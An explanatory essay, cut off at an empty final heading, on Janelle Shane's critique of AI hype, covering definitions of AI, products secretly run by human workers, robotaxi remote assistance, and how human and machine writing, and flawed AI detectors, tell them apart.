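# Janelle Shane on AI hype and on people passed off as AI

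## What Shane counts as AI, and what else is sold under the name

Janelle Shane is an optics researcher who writes about artificial intelligence for general readers. She has a master's degree in physics and a doctorate in electrical engineering, according to her publisher's page (Hachette Book Group, *Janelle Shane*). She works with lasers for a living, and her hobby is neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and are loosely modeled on brain cells, according to UC San Diego's profile of its former student (2017). She has written the blog AI Weirdness since 2016. She started it after a list of machine-written recipes calling for shredded bourbon and chopped water caught her interest, she recalled in *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous* (Scientific American). She reached a wider audience in 2019 with a TED talk, *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, and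 a popular book, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, named after a pickup line that a neural network produced.

Shane argues that much of what companies sell as AI is really something else: a hidden person, or a program far simpler than the name suggests. She also argues that inflated claims give the public a false idea of what AI can do. Both arguments depend on what one is prepared to call AI, and her book begins there. Suppose a company advertises an "AI-powered chatbot." Shane lists what the customer might actually get:

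- a machine with opinions and feelings, like C-3PO in *Star Wars*;
- an algorithm that has learned to guess how people tend to respond to a given phrase;
- a spreadsheet that matches words in the question to a library of ready-made answers;
- an underpaid person in some remote location who types every reply;
- a fully scripted conversation, in which human and machine both deliver lines that someone wrote beforehand.

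People have called all of these AI, but Shane uses the term only for the learned algorithm. In a 2020 interview, Penumbric's *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, she said the confusion matters because customers carry expectations from one meaning to another. If a lender says that an AI decides who deserves a loan, someone who pictures a superhuman mind may assume that the decision is a good one. She describes the reality as closer to a spreadsheet that weighs some variables and may be completely wrong.

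Shane formally defines AI as "a particular style of computer program called a machine learning algorithm," which she says is how programmers mostly use the term. The programmer supplies only a goal, such as a set of examples to imitate or a game score to raise, and the algorithm works out its own rules by trial and error. In a rules-based program, by contrast, the programmer has to know every step of the task and write each one out.

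A chart in the book sorts "things called AI" accordingly. Neural networks count, and so do several older, simpler techniques: Markov chains, which pick each next word or letter according to what usually follows the last few; random forests, which combine the votes of many small decision trees; and genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions. Rules-based programs do not count, nor do science fiction AIs, robots reading scripts, humans in robot costumes or humans hired to pretend to be AIs. The chart sorts programs by where their rules came from, not by how clever they are, so a chess program built on handwritten rules is excluded however well it plays.

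### The same joke, made two ways

Shane explains the difference by having a computer tell knock-knock jokes. To program this with rules, she first works out the structure of the joke herself. The first two lines never change, and the rest depends on a name and a punchline, so the program has only two slots to fill. She then lists names and matching punchlines. "Lettuce" goes with "in, it's cold out here!" and "Harry" goes with "up, it's cold out here!" The program picks a pair and puts it into the template.

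At this stage the program can only repeat jokes that Shane already knows. To get new ones, she adds another slot, where other phrases can replace the complaint about the cold, as in "Harry up, I'm being attacked by eels!" The eels can be swapped for an angry bee or a manta ray. Two of the four punchlines on her list mention the cold, so ten substitute phrases would give twenty well-formed jokes, but all of them would rest on the same two puns. More elaborate rules, covering rhyme or pronunciation, could produce puns that nobody has thought of. One person who tried this found that the program used sayings so obscure that almost nobody got the jokes. Even then, Shane points out, the programmer is telling the computer exactly how to solve the problem.

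In the machine learning version, Shane gives a neural network a file of existing knock-knock jokes instead of rules for writing them. The network builds its output from letters and punctuation, and at first it produces random characters. The training procedure compares these with the real jokes and slightly adjusts the network's internal connections so that its next attempt will be a little closer. Each adjustment is small because a network that changed too much with every example might memorize the text. The cycle then repeats with another batch of jokes.

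At first the network outputs only the letter K and spaces, which are common enough in knock-knock jokes that it is right some of the time. Then it starts putting question marks at the ends of lines. Next it learns that "o" often comes before "ck," and fills a page with the word "Whock." Within minutes it has learned the two opening lines, which it uses from then on. The rest takes much longer, because the name in the third line has to be repeated in the fourth and the network keeps getting it wrong. For a while it also ends every joke with a long string of o's, because the training data (the examples it learned from) included one joke about a cow with no lips, whose punchline is mostly that letter.

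Eventually the network produces jokes with the correct structure, though most make no sense and many borrow pieces from the training data. In one that works, the name is Alec and the punchline is "Alec- Knock Knock jokes." That joke was not in the training data. Shane attributes it to luck and compares it to monkeys typing Shakespeare if they had forever. She thinks it almost impossible that the network understood puns from so few examples.

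The template easily produces better jokes, and it never misspells a word or loses track of a name. The advantage of the learned version is that nobody had to understand the task beforehand. The same program will imitate whatever file it is given, and Shane used it to generate bird species ("Snowy Mourning Heron-Robin"), perfumes, and a recipe for Basic Clam Frosting. A programmer using templates would have to start over each time. For some tasks, nobody can write a template that works. A rule that looks for two eyes, two ears, a nose and a tail would also match a mouse, and it would miss a cat that is curled up or facing away. A program trained on tens of thousands of cat pictures can recognize cats most of the time without anyone having defined one.

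The example is partly dated, because Shane's network had to learn spelling from scratch using a small file of jokes. Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, first train on enormous quantities of text. She had already noted the change in AI Weirdness' *An AI's idea of a prank*, where she tried GPT-2, a language model that had learned its words from millions of web pages but still missed the point of jokes. In the Scientific American interview she called it "almost a shame" that ChatGPT and its rivals produce such coherent text. The gibberish in her example was typical of small networks on a laptop and does not represent machine learning now, but the distinction between written rules and learned ones still holds.

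### Simple programs with an impressive name

Many products combine the two. Shane's example is the telephone line that lets bank customers ask about their accounts. A machine learning algorithm turns the caller's speech into one of the options on a menu. Rules that a programmer wrote determine what is on the menu and which account belongs to the caller. A bank that advertised the line as "AI-powered" would be telling the truth about the speech recognition. But better speech recognition would not let the caller do anything that the menu lacks. (Other services pass difficult cases to a human employee, an arrangement Shane calls pseudo-AI.)

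Heliograf, the Washington Post's automated storytelling software, is closer to the joke template. The Post introduced it publicly at the 2016 Olympics, where it inserted results from the International Olympic Committee's data into stories with blanks. Jeremy Gilbert, then the paper's director of strategic initiatives, compared it to "reverse Mad Libs" in the Columbia Journalism Review article *Washington Post bot gets a floor exercise in Rio* (2016). Mad Libs is a party game in which players supply the missing words of a prewritten story. If a score fell outside the range that the developers thought possible, the software alerted the newsroom and a reporter looked into it. Heliograf later covered elections and high school football, and it produced 850 articles in its first year, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post’s robot reporter has published 850 articles*.

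Two of Heliograf's football reports follow the same template. Shane (2018), in *The Way To Tell If A Bot Is Actually A Human*, quoted one in which a team "defeated Mount St. Joseph in a close game on Saturday, 30-28." The media commentator Dan Kennedy, in *Gannett’s failed attempt to cover school sports with AI raises eyebrows*, quoted another in which the home team "triumphed over" its visitors "in a close game on Thursday, 20-14." Only the verb and the details from a table of scores differ. Shane thought the results competent but dull. She objected that the method cannot report events outside its data. If a horse ran onto the field, for example, Heliograf would have no column for it. Poynter (2016) quoted a release in which the Post's director of data science described the software as "sophisticated artificial intelligence."

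A later case shows how little readers can learn from the label "AI". In August 2023 the newspaper company Gannett ran automated high school sports reports from a product called Lede AI. Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) reported that Gannett paused the project after one story ran with raw placeholders where the two teams' mascots should have been. Kennedy, a professional media observer going by the product's name and output, wondered whether the problem was generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, which might be more finicky than the Post's older tool. But Lede AI wasn't using generative AI. Its co-founder, Jay Allred, told Micah Loewinger in a radio interview, *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*, that the software sorted games into scenarios such as a blowout or a late comeback, chose a prewritten template and filled in the variables. People had written every word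 in the database, including the much-mocked "close encounter of the athletic kind."

### Is it wrong to call a rules-based program AI?

Programs that follow rules from human experts have counted as AI for most of the field's history. They date from the 1950s and were the dominant kind of AI until machine learning eclipsed them in the 2010s, according to the Computer History Museum's *Worry and Wonder*. They are still called AI. A University of Illinois course text describes "classical AI," some of it entirely human-written, as widely used in 2026 where a problem is well defined and computing power is limited. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The researchers who launched the field in 1956 proposed to work on programming languages and computational complexity as well as neural networks.

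Official definitions are also broader than Shane's. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, includes machine learning and "symbolic or knowledge-based" systems, which rely on explicit descriptions that people may have written. The European Union's AI Act, whose definition has applied since February 2025, covers machines that infer from their input "how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that phrase and count as AI an early medical expert system, which reasons from symptoms to a diagnosis using knowledge that doctors supplied. In Shane's chart, that system would be a rules-based program, not AI.

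But the Commission excludes software that only carries out fixed, human-written instructions, such as a database filter or an ordinary spreadsheet. Heliograf, as Gilbert described it, would therefore probably fall outside the law's definition as well as Shane's. The Commission also excludes some very simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, even if they technically count as machine learning. European law is narrower here than Shane's definition, which requires only that the program found its own rules.

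The boundary is unclear. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that searches possible moves using a handwritten scoring formula. Its guidelines are not binding, and it advises readers to assess each system on its own characteristics.

A company that sells an expert system as AI is therefore using the word in an established sense, and Shane's definition doesn't show that it is lying. She does not quite claim that it does. She adopts the definition "for the purposes of this book," and a year earlier, in the article that mentioned Heliograf, she had called the software "an A.I." Her complaint in the Penumbric interview is easier to defend. She said some sellers take advantage of the term's blurry meaning by calling a very simple algorithm AI because it sounds futuristic and perhaps better than a person.

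Her narrower usage helps a buyer anticipate how the product will go wrong and who can fix it. When readers laughed at Lede AI's phrases, Allred's team deleted them from the database. Nobody can do that with a rule that a neural network has learned, because no one wrote the rule down and it is spread across the network's internal connections. Shane once noticed that a Microsoft image-labeling product reported sheep in green fields that had none. She could only guess that it had learned to associate grass with the word "sheep", and she tested the guess by showing it sheep in other places, which it tended to label as cats or dogs. A buyer can ask to see the rules of a rules-based product, but with a machine learning product needs to know what examples it learned from and how it did on cases unlike them.

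The definition is much less useful as a guide to quality or power. It puts a phone's predictive text in the same category as the strongest current language model, and the gap between them has grown enormously since 2019. In a 2023 talk, *The Distinguished Speaker Series with Janelle Shane*, she still treated "today's machine learning algorithms" as a single group, all of them narrow. A learned program is also not always the better choice. A newspaper that wants Friday's football scores in plain sentences may well be better off with a template, which will be accurate as long as the table of scores is.

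## People doing the work of a supposed AI

Companies also sell products as AI when people do much or all of the work. Shane described two forms of this practice in her 2018 article for the online magazine Slate. In one, there is no AI, and people behind a mock-up produce everything the customer sees. In the other, the company has a real program, and employees step in when it performs poorly. She called both "pseudo-AI" and noted that the more optimistic name is "hybrid AI." In her book a year later, she used "pseudo-AI" only for programs that hand over to people.

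A mock-up can show that customers want a service, but it is no evidence that anyone can build the program. A handover system contains a program, but an outsider can't easily find out how much of the work the program does.

### Why companies use people

Shane's main explanation is cost. A company has to pay to train a machine learning algorithm before the first customer arrives, whereas it can hire people as the work comes in. Suppose building the program costs $500,000 and it then saves a dollar per request. The company would break even after 500,000 requests, which a start-up with a few hundred customers may never reach. Shane wrote that at small scales, people are also easier to set up and better at the job.

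A mock-up lets a company test the reactions of investors or customers before it spends money on building the technology. RealClearBooks' *You Can't Trust the AI Hype* (2023) describes an example from after Shane's article. An AI specialist at a large company outside the technology industry had an intern watch footage and label it by hand, then called the result AI. He said "we can build the tech later" if the people he was showing it to liked it.

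It is hard to say how common this is. According to a book club's guide to her book, Shane reported that 40 percent of European start-ups classed as AI companies in 2019 used no AI. That suggests the label was unreliable, but many of those companies may have been running ordinary software rather than secretly having people do the work.

The cost argument for passing people off as an AI is also weaker now for anything that involves text. In 2018 a start-up that wanted a capable chatbot had to collect examples and train one. Today it can pay a small amount per request to use a language model that somebody else has trained. The argument may still hold for unusual tasks or those where mistakes are expensive.

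### The sheep experiment

Shane's clearest example of how hidden workers can distort a comparison between products involves Microsoft's image-labeling service, which reported sheep in empty green fields. In AI Weirdness (2018), she described zooming in on one such photograph and inspecting every speck without finding any sheep. The service also tagged sheep in a second picture, where she knew that some had been nearby but none were in the frame. It did the same with every landscape of that type she gave it.

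She then looked at the opposite case, real animals in places where sheep and goats don't usually appear. She collected examples in a Twitter thread, and for most of these she used a different captioning program, NeuralTalk2. The programs made mistakes of this kind:

| What the picture showed | What the programs reported |
|---|---|
| Sheep indoors | Cats |
| A sheep or goat in someone's arms | A dog |
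| Sheep on leashes | Dogs |
| Sheep in cars | Dogs or cats |
| Sheep in water | Sometimes birds or polar bears |
| Sheep painted orange | Flowers |
| Goats in trees | Birds or giraffes |

Shane's guess about grass would also explain these mistakes. Nothing in their training had forced the networks to learn that "sheep" meant the animal rather than what she called "a sort of treeless grassiness." A furry texture in a kitchen suggested a cat for the same reason. Her test was informal: she was looking for funny mistakes and gave no error rate, so it shows how such a program can go wrong but not how often.

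Shane wrote in Slate that Cloudsight was one of the few services not fooled by sheep in unusual places. Cloudsight advertised a combination of "the best of human and machine intelligence," and it had told the Associated Press that it sent the trickier images to human employees. A photo of a sheep in a kitchen could be one of those images. But Shane couldn't confirm whether a person had labeled any particular photo, because the service had a built-in delay of several seconds either way.

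Cloudsight was fairly open about using people, and it may have been the better product for a customer who only wanted accurate labels. But the comparison with Microsoft was partly between a program and a person, so anyone who took Cloudsight's results as a measure of image recognition in 2018 would have wrongly concluded that software could already recognize the sheep.

### Assistants that needed assistants

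Shane's other main example is M, a personal assistant that Facebook launched in August 2015. Users could ask it to reserve a hotel, book theater tickets or recommend a restaurant, and people helped the software with requests it couldn't manage. The trouble was that users could ask for anything. The engineer who started the project recalled that they would ask about tomorrow's weather, then Italian restaurants, then immigration, and eventually they would ask M to organize their wedding. By January 2018 M still needed so much human guidance that Facebook shut it down, according to the guide to Shane's book.

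M's helpers were supposed to be temporary, but they were still needed because the requests were so varied. Shane concluded from cases like this that, for many years to come, a chatbot that could deal sensibly with a wide range of topics would probably have people behind it. But current language models can discuss all four of those requests without human help, so a chatbot's ability to handle many topics is no longer a reason to suspect a hidden person.

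Google's Duplex, which telephones businesses on a user's behalf, turned out to be similar. In her article, Shane mentioned the assistant's convincing "ums" and "uhs," which had made headlines that May, as an example of what software could imitate. A year after its launch, 40 percent of Duplex calls needed human help, according to RealClearBooks, and in 25 percent a person was on the line from the start. The software could make such calls, but people who had heard only the demonstration could not know how often it did so on its own.

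Robots can cause the same confusion. At an event in October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots served cocktails and mingled with guests. *AI's AURA* (Vora and Atanasoski, 2026) describes the scene as an enactment of the old dream of automated labor. Within days, news broke that people had been helping to operate the robots remotely. A robot that a person can steer through a crowd is still an engineering achievement, but it isn't evidence that the robot can find its own way around.

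### Private data and hidden workers

People who think they are dealing with software may reveal things they wouldn't show a stranger. Shane noted that companies had repeatedly been criticized for promising an AI and then passing customers' voicemails, expense reports and personal schedules to human employees. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) credited the Guardian journalist Olivia Solon with documenting the rise of "pseudo-AI," including at services that scanned users' inboxes. The expense app Expensify admitted in 2017 that people had transcribed some of the receipts that its scanning technology was supposed to read.

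*The ethical and legal ramifications of using pseudo AI*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes start-up workers reading the receipts and emails of people who didn't know anyone was looking. This is harmful even when the work is done well. A human transcriber may read a receipt more accurately than a program, but the customer may still object to a stranger learning where they had dinner.

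The workers have their own complaints. In *Pseudo AI*, an episode of their podcast, Walch and Schmelzer recall a 2016 Bloomberg report on people who spent 12 hours a day pretending to be chatbots for the scheduling services X.ai and Clara. Shane was concerned that a customer who had been arguing with an incompetent bot might not notice when a person took over, and might go on being rude.

In *Humans masquerading as AI*, Humbert quotes a more recent account from a worker who impersonated AI companions, chatbots that simulate affection. The worker believed that the conversations were also being used to train the software that would replace the people. Humbert concludes that any chatbot is as likely as not to have a person controlling it at least some of the time. One worker's story can't support that conclusion, and the large chatbots answer too many people, too quickly, for hidden typists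 to write much of their output. The story is better evidence about small companion services, where users disclose some of the most intimate things that anyone tells a machine.

The writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor coined the word "fauxtomation" for automation that conceals the labor behind it. In *The Automation Charade*, she argues that people who believe the hype fail to see and value the work of others, and think machines are smarter than they really are. Shane more often makes the second point. Taylor links the two because the machine gets credit for what the worker did.

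### When human review is normal

Big Medium's *The humans hiding behind the chatbots* argues that product designers have good reasons to put a person in the bot's role during a small trial. The designers learn what customers ask for, settle on a tone, and collect examples for training the eventual program. The article also warns that the work is mind-numbing and shouldn't become anybody's long-term job. IAPP likewise calls pseudo-AI a common way to build a prototype, though one that ideally never reaches the public.

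People also remain involved in building AI that works. The researcher Sasha Luccioni, in AI Now Institute's *America already has an AI underclass*, credits targeted human feedback with the largest single improvement in language models between GPT-2 and GPT-4. It would be odd to call GPT-4 pseudo-AI on that account. Those people did their work before the user typed a question, and the model produced the answer without them. (Luccioni and others do argue that companies deliberately play down how much they depend on such workers.)

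It matters at what stage a person is involved. Labeling examples for future training is part of making the product. Checking a sample of finished work is quality control, which most industries have. But if a customer's request can't be completed until a person deals with it, that person is doing some of the job the company attributes to AI.

Amazon's Just Walk Out is hard to place on this scale. The checkout system's cameras and sensors are meant to record what shoppers take so that they can leave without stopping to pay. In May 2023 The Information reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system as of mid-2022. About 700 of every 1,000 transactions needed human review in 2022, according to reports summarized in The Verge Today's *Amazon just walk out cashierless ai india*. The story drew a much larger audience in April 2024, after Amazon said it was removing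 the system from its US grocery stores. By then, some versions of the story described the workers as remote cashiers who watched people shop.

Amazon called these reports "erroneous." It said its staff annotated real and AI-generated shopping data to improve the system and did not run the stores. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports that its Just Walk Out technology* quotes the company as saying that most AI systems improve through such annotation. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, compared it to any other AI that "places a high value on accuracy, where human reviewers are common." In an interview with Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, he also called a theory about why the grocery stores were dropping the system "overblown." The Information itself complained that its year-old reporting had become distorted as it spread.

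But Amazon's denial was consistent with a good deal of human work. In a statement to USA Today, which Ohio State University reproduces, the company said that employees also "validate a small portion of shopping visits" by reviewing recorded clips. That contradicts the claim that cashiers watched live, but a shopper's bill may still sometimes have had to wait for a reviewer, since a person can correct a bill from a recording too. The earlier figure of seventy percent in 2022 and the small portion in 2024 could both be true if the software had improved, or if the two sides were counting different kinds of review.

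On this evidence, "a thousand people in India pretending to be an AI" is an unfair description of Just Walk Out. But Amazon did encourage a misleading impression. One of its executives compared the technology to "magic" in September 2023, so the company should not be surprised if customers feel deceived when they learn that people do ordinary quality control.

### Driverless cars and their remote staff

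When Shane's book came out in 2019, she could reasonably classify self-driving cars as pseudo-AI because, although the program might steer along a highway, a driver had to be ready to take control at any moment. According to the guide's summary of the book, Shane doubted that this would change soon. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, had logged six million miles on the road and five billion in simulation, and its software still wasn't ready to drive alone. One company's car had trouble on a bridge because the roads in its training data all had grass beside them, and Shane wondered how such a car would respond to an emu.

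Waymo has since removed the human driver. Herger (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* that the company operates some 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 US metropolitan areas. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* that in July 2026 it was preparing to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Waymo's own safety analyses have found that its cars are in fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

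Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, points out that Waymo, its competitor Zoox and the now-closed Cruise have all employed technicians to assist their cars remotely. Waymo says its remote staff answer queries from a car about a confusing scene while the software goes on driving. Cruise's cars seem to have needed a lot of help. Guillaud reports that the company had 1.5 workers for every vehicle, and Walch and Schmelzer say it confirmed that its cars needed human assistance every four to five miles.

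Under Shane's definition, a Waymo car might count as pseudo-AI because a person is available when the software gets stuck. But the definition doesn't distinguish a driver who must be ready to grab the wheel within a second from a technician who occasionally advises one of many cars. A passenger would learn much more from knowing how often the cars request help and what happens when nobody responds.

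Shane's worry about unfamiliar situations has held up better. Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). On July 4, 2026, fireworks and traffic jams disrupted the cars in San Francisco, and many ran down their batteries and made the jams worse. This and an earlier disruption in December led the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, to urge members of Congress to regulate robotaxis, according to Guillaud.

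Companies often describe their human workers as stopgaps until the technology catches up. In Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks*, a conversation with the writer Joanne McNeil about her book, the interviewer replies that the workers are placeholders "for an ideal that never comes." That was true of M, but Waymo did replace its safety drivers in much of its service, though it kept other people on call. An investor therefore can't dismiss the stopgap argument in principle, but should ask whether the share of work that people do is falling.

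### When the secret becomes a crime

Since Shane wrote, passing people off as AI has led to criminal charges. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. He had told investors that AI completed users' online purchases without human help except in unusual cases. According to the indictment, the software completed effectively none of the purchases automatically, and contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere entered the orders by hand. Investors had put more than $40 million into the company.

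The charges were about what Saniger told those investors. Employing people to place orders is legal, and Nate could have called itself a shopping service with a large staff. It would presumably have raised less money that way. Investors expect software to serve ten times as many customers without ten times the wages, so a secret workforce matters to them even if customers receive all their orders.

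People who have learned to expect a hidden workforce behind an AI can be too quick to believe in one. Posts on social media claimed that the AI of Builder.ai, a London start-up that collapsed in May 2025, had really been 700 engineers in India. Former employees disputed this to Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. They said the company employed many developers to build apps for its clients, while a separate team worked on real AI tools.

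### Telling customers who is there

Shane proposes that companies identify their bots, partly because she often asks chatbots silly questions to see what they will do. With pseudo-AI, a person may take over at any point, and experimenting on someone who is just trying to do their job is rude and possibly harmful. When she asked a Whole Foods recipe service on Facebook Messenger whether it was a bot, it replied that it couldn't find that and suggested that she search with emojis.

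A label at the start of the conversation would have answered her question, but it would not be enough for a hybrid service. Once an employee takes over, "you are talking to a bot" is false, so the company has to announce the change. For customer service, Shane's book suggests a simpler measure, a button that lets the customer ask for a person. This would spare both sides the argument with the bot.

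Labels on chatbots also don't help customers whose receipts go to a transcriber or shoppers whose visits end up in video clips, because neither group is having a conversation. They would need to know beforehand that a person might see the material. Cloudsight disclosed its use of people while still offering the service, so its customers could decide which photographs to send.

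## Telling human writing from machine writing

People also pretend to be AI for fun. In June 2018 the comedian Keaton Patti tweeted that he had forced a bot to watch 1,000 hours of commercials for Olive Garden, an American chain of Italian restaurants, and then had it write its own. The dishes in the script included "warm and defeated pasta nachos" and "lasagna wings with extra Italy." The script went viral, and some readers asked whether the bot was real.

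Shane explained on Twitter why a person had probably written the script. A neural network produces more of whatever it learned from. Gizmodo's *Don't Be Fooled by the 'Forced a Bot' Meme* quotes her as saying that one trained on commercials would give you "video out, not a script with stage directions." She also noted that 1,000 hours would require 120,000 different thirty-second commercials. Programs that could describe pictures did exist in 2018, including the captioning program she had tried on sheep, but they had learned from pictures that people had already described in writing.

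The script was also too coherent for a network of the time, which would have introduced characters and then dropped them. Its jokes are absurd, but the same characters stay until the end. Nobody had explained how the bot worked, either. *3 steps to help you work out whether something was written*, a Futurism article republished by the World Economic Forum, argues that anyone who had built such a program would be boasting about how they trained it. Patti told Gizmodo only that he was happy people were "enjoying the bot's work."

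Shane was right that Patti wrote the script himself. She thought some of these parodies were funny but wished people wouldn't present them as the work of bots, because a parody only works if the audience knows what the real thing is like. Malthe Erslev takes a more generous view in *On Bots, Mimicry, and Bot Mimicry*, where he regards this kind of parody as inquiry rather than deception. He treats the tweet as an example of "bot mimicry," a small literary form in which a person imitates software that imitates people. He argues that Patti was copying his readers' idea of how a bot would sound, not any particular program, and that the joke prompts them to examine that idea.

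That may describe what Patti was doing, but it doesn't answer Shane's complaint, which was about the readers. Someone who mistakes the script for real output ends up believing that a program in 2018 could watch television and write a comic scene about it.

### What gave a machine away in 2018

In her Slate article that year, Shane named a poor memory and a narrow range of subjects as two signs of machine-written text. She illustrated the first with "Shake Stew Market," a recipe by a neural network she had trained on 30 megabytes of cookbooks. The ingredients include potatoes, pork chops, shrimp, garlic, chili powder and a pound of "bayular." The directions involve waiting for a lemon to open and adding almonds, eggs and vinegar, none of which are on the list. Garlic is about the only listed ingredient they clearly use. Shane concluded that, apart from very formulaic text, anything that stayed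 coherent for more than a few sentences was probably written by a person or was a program's output that a person had heavily edited.

For the second sign, Shane chatted with the Whole Foods recipe service. It posted suitable recipes when she asked for guacamole, then for guacamole made from green peas, then for an avocado recipe other than guacamole. But when she asked how to tell whether an avocado is ripe, it posted a recipe for edamame guacamole, and when she asked about a favorite Star Wars character, it posted one for sautéed shrimp with polenta. The exchange is convincing evidence that no attentive person was answering, but it doesn't show that the bot had learned anything, because an ordinary search box connected to a recipe collection could behave the same way.

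Shane told Futurism about a third sign, that neural networks copied the surface of a text without getting the meaning behind it. The recipe, for example, has a title, quantities, a cooking time and a yield of four servings, but nobody could cook it.

Shane warned readers against treating mistakes as a sign of human writing. In early Turing tests, where judges exchange typed messages and guess who is human, a spelling error often identified the person, because bots used tidy prewritten lines. By 2018 many chatbots had learned from casual human writing and made the same kinds of errors.

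Shane admitted that she could not reliably tell whether she was chatting with a customer service bot or an employee, because with pseudo-AI her strange questions might themselves cause a person to take over from the bot.

### How the signs aged

Shane blamed both weaknesses mainly on limited computing power, and she expected them to last. She told Futurism that "for many years yet" a well-written story with a coherent plot and clever wordplay would mean a human had done most of the work. She said much the same about chatbots that could talk about a wide range of topics.

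Memory began to fail as a sign of human writing eight months after Patti's tweet, because a program could now write a few coherent sentences. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, and Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019) printed GPT-2's answer to a homework question about the causes of the American Civil War. The answer is grammatical and stays on the subject, though its argument is circular. Shane tried the program that week and found even its weakest version far more coherent than any network she had trained. That November, *GPT-2 and You* (Cohen, 2019) quoted OpenAI's description of a model that "generates coherent paragraphs of text."

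Narrow scope stopped being a reliable sign of machine writing on November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It made plenty of mistakes, but it could discuss avocados and Star Wars in the same conversation. The release came a little over four years after Shane's forecast, sooner than her phrase "many years" suggests. Her explanation was more accurate. Developers overcame the limits partly by spending enormous sums on computing, as she later observed, and partly by using newer designs that could look back over much more text.

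By 2025 language models could pass for people in live conversation, depending on the setup. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then pick the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked GPT-4o, one of the baseline systems, only 21 percent of the time, slightly less than ELIZA, a rules-based chatbot from the 1960s.

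The same has happened in fiction. In May 2026 readers accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The author has since been cleared of misconduct. In 2018 the story's quality would have been a good defense, but by 2026 readers found it quite believable that a machine had written a prizewinner.

Shane's third sign is harder to dismiss as outdated. In her later interview with Scientific American, she said the kinds of mistakes programs make had not changed since the beginning. Her example was a giraffe born without spots in 2023, which image-labeling programs described as spotted because giraffes usually are. Such mistakes may reveal something about a program's understanding, but they are little help in sorting texts, since a polished machine-written essay may contain none.

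Experienced readers now look for different signs, many of them signs of too much polish. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge articles, half by journalists and half by language models. Four readers who seldom or never used such models for writing were confident but did about as well as chance, catching 57 percent of the machine-written articles and misjudging about half of the human ones. The majority vote of five frequent users was right on 299 of 300 articles. These users noticed words that models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial," as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical errors than current models do, so grammar, a clue Shane had given up on, was useful again.

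These signs may also become unreliable. One of the five experts caught at least 87 percent of the machine-written articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17 percent when the researchers switched to a newer model, o1-pro, because the expert had relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing.

Futurism's question, "Did they show their work?", is still more useful than the textual signs, though the original reasoning is obsolete. People no longer need to train a network to produce a comic script, so it isn't suspicious if they don't mention training, and current models can take in video and write about it. But someone who presents a text as AI-written can still name the model, share the instructions and show the unedited output. It also helps to know how many attempts they discarded. Shane usually had to pick out the best lines to make her own lists funny.

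### People mistaken for machines

As machine text improved, readers began to suspect people who write well of using AI. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes Jenny Campbell, a deaf Reddit user who has relied on writing since childhood. In five months, she had to defend herself against about a dozen accusations of using AI, the first after she wrote three careful paragraphs of advice to a stranger. She has since stopped using em dashes and started making mistakes on purpose.

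The same accusation can seem more authoritative when it comes from software. *Don't use AI detectors for anything important* (Shane, June 2023) discusses a Stanford study of AI detectors, programs meant to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Shane had already called it unethical to use them to catch cheating, because they label some human writing as machine-written.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with 5 percent of the American essays. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

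The researchers suspected the cause was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. Machine text tends to be predictable, so many detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. But people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text predictable too. To test this, the researchers asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays the word choices of a native speaker, and the false-positive rate fell to 12 percent. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the false-positive rate for those essays rose from 5 to 57 percent. These results are stronger evidence than the original comparison, in which the two groups of students differed in age and assignment as well as language.

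Detectors were also easy to fool. They caught up to 100 percent of a set of college essays written by ChatGPT, but at most 13 percent after ChatGPT rewrote them in "literary language." Shane concluded that a student who used AI to write or reword an essay was less likely to be flagged than one who hadn't used it at all.

Shane then ran part of her own book through AI detectors. One rated it "very likely to be AI-written." Another, which had made no errors on the American essays in the Stanford study, rated it "moderately likely" (Pastis, 2023, *‘Don’t use AI detectors for anything important’*). The sentence that looked most human described a sandwich of jam, ice cubes and old socks. ChatGPT's literary version, which changed the socks to "forsaken hosiery," passed as entirely human.

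One passage can't give an error rate, but it shows how little a perfect score on a small sample proves. As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no errors on *n* texts could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*. For 88 essays, that is 3.4 percent, or about one innocent student in thirty. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already old. OpenAI dropped its own detector in July 2023, according to the Mozilla Foundation.

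### Detectors since 2023

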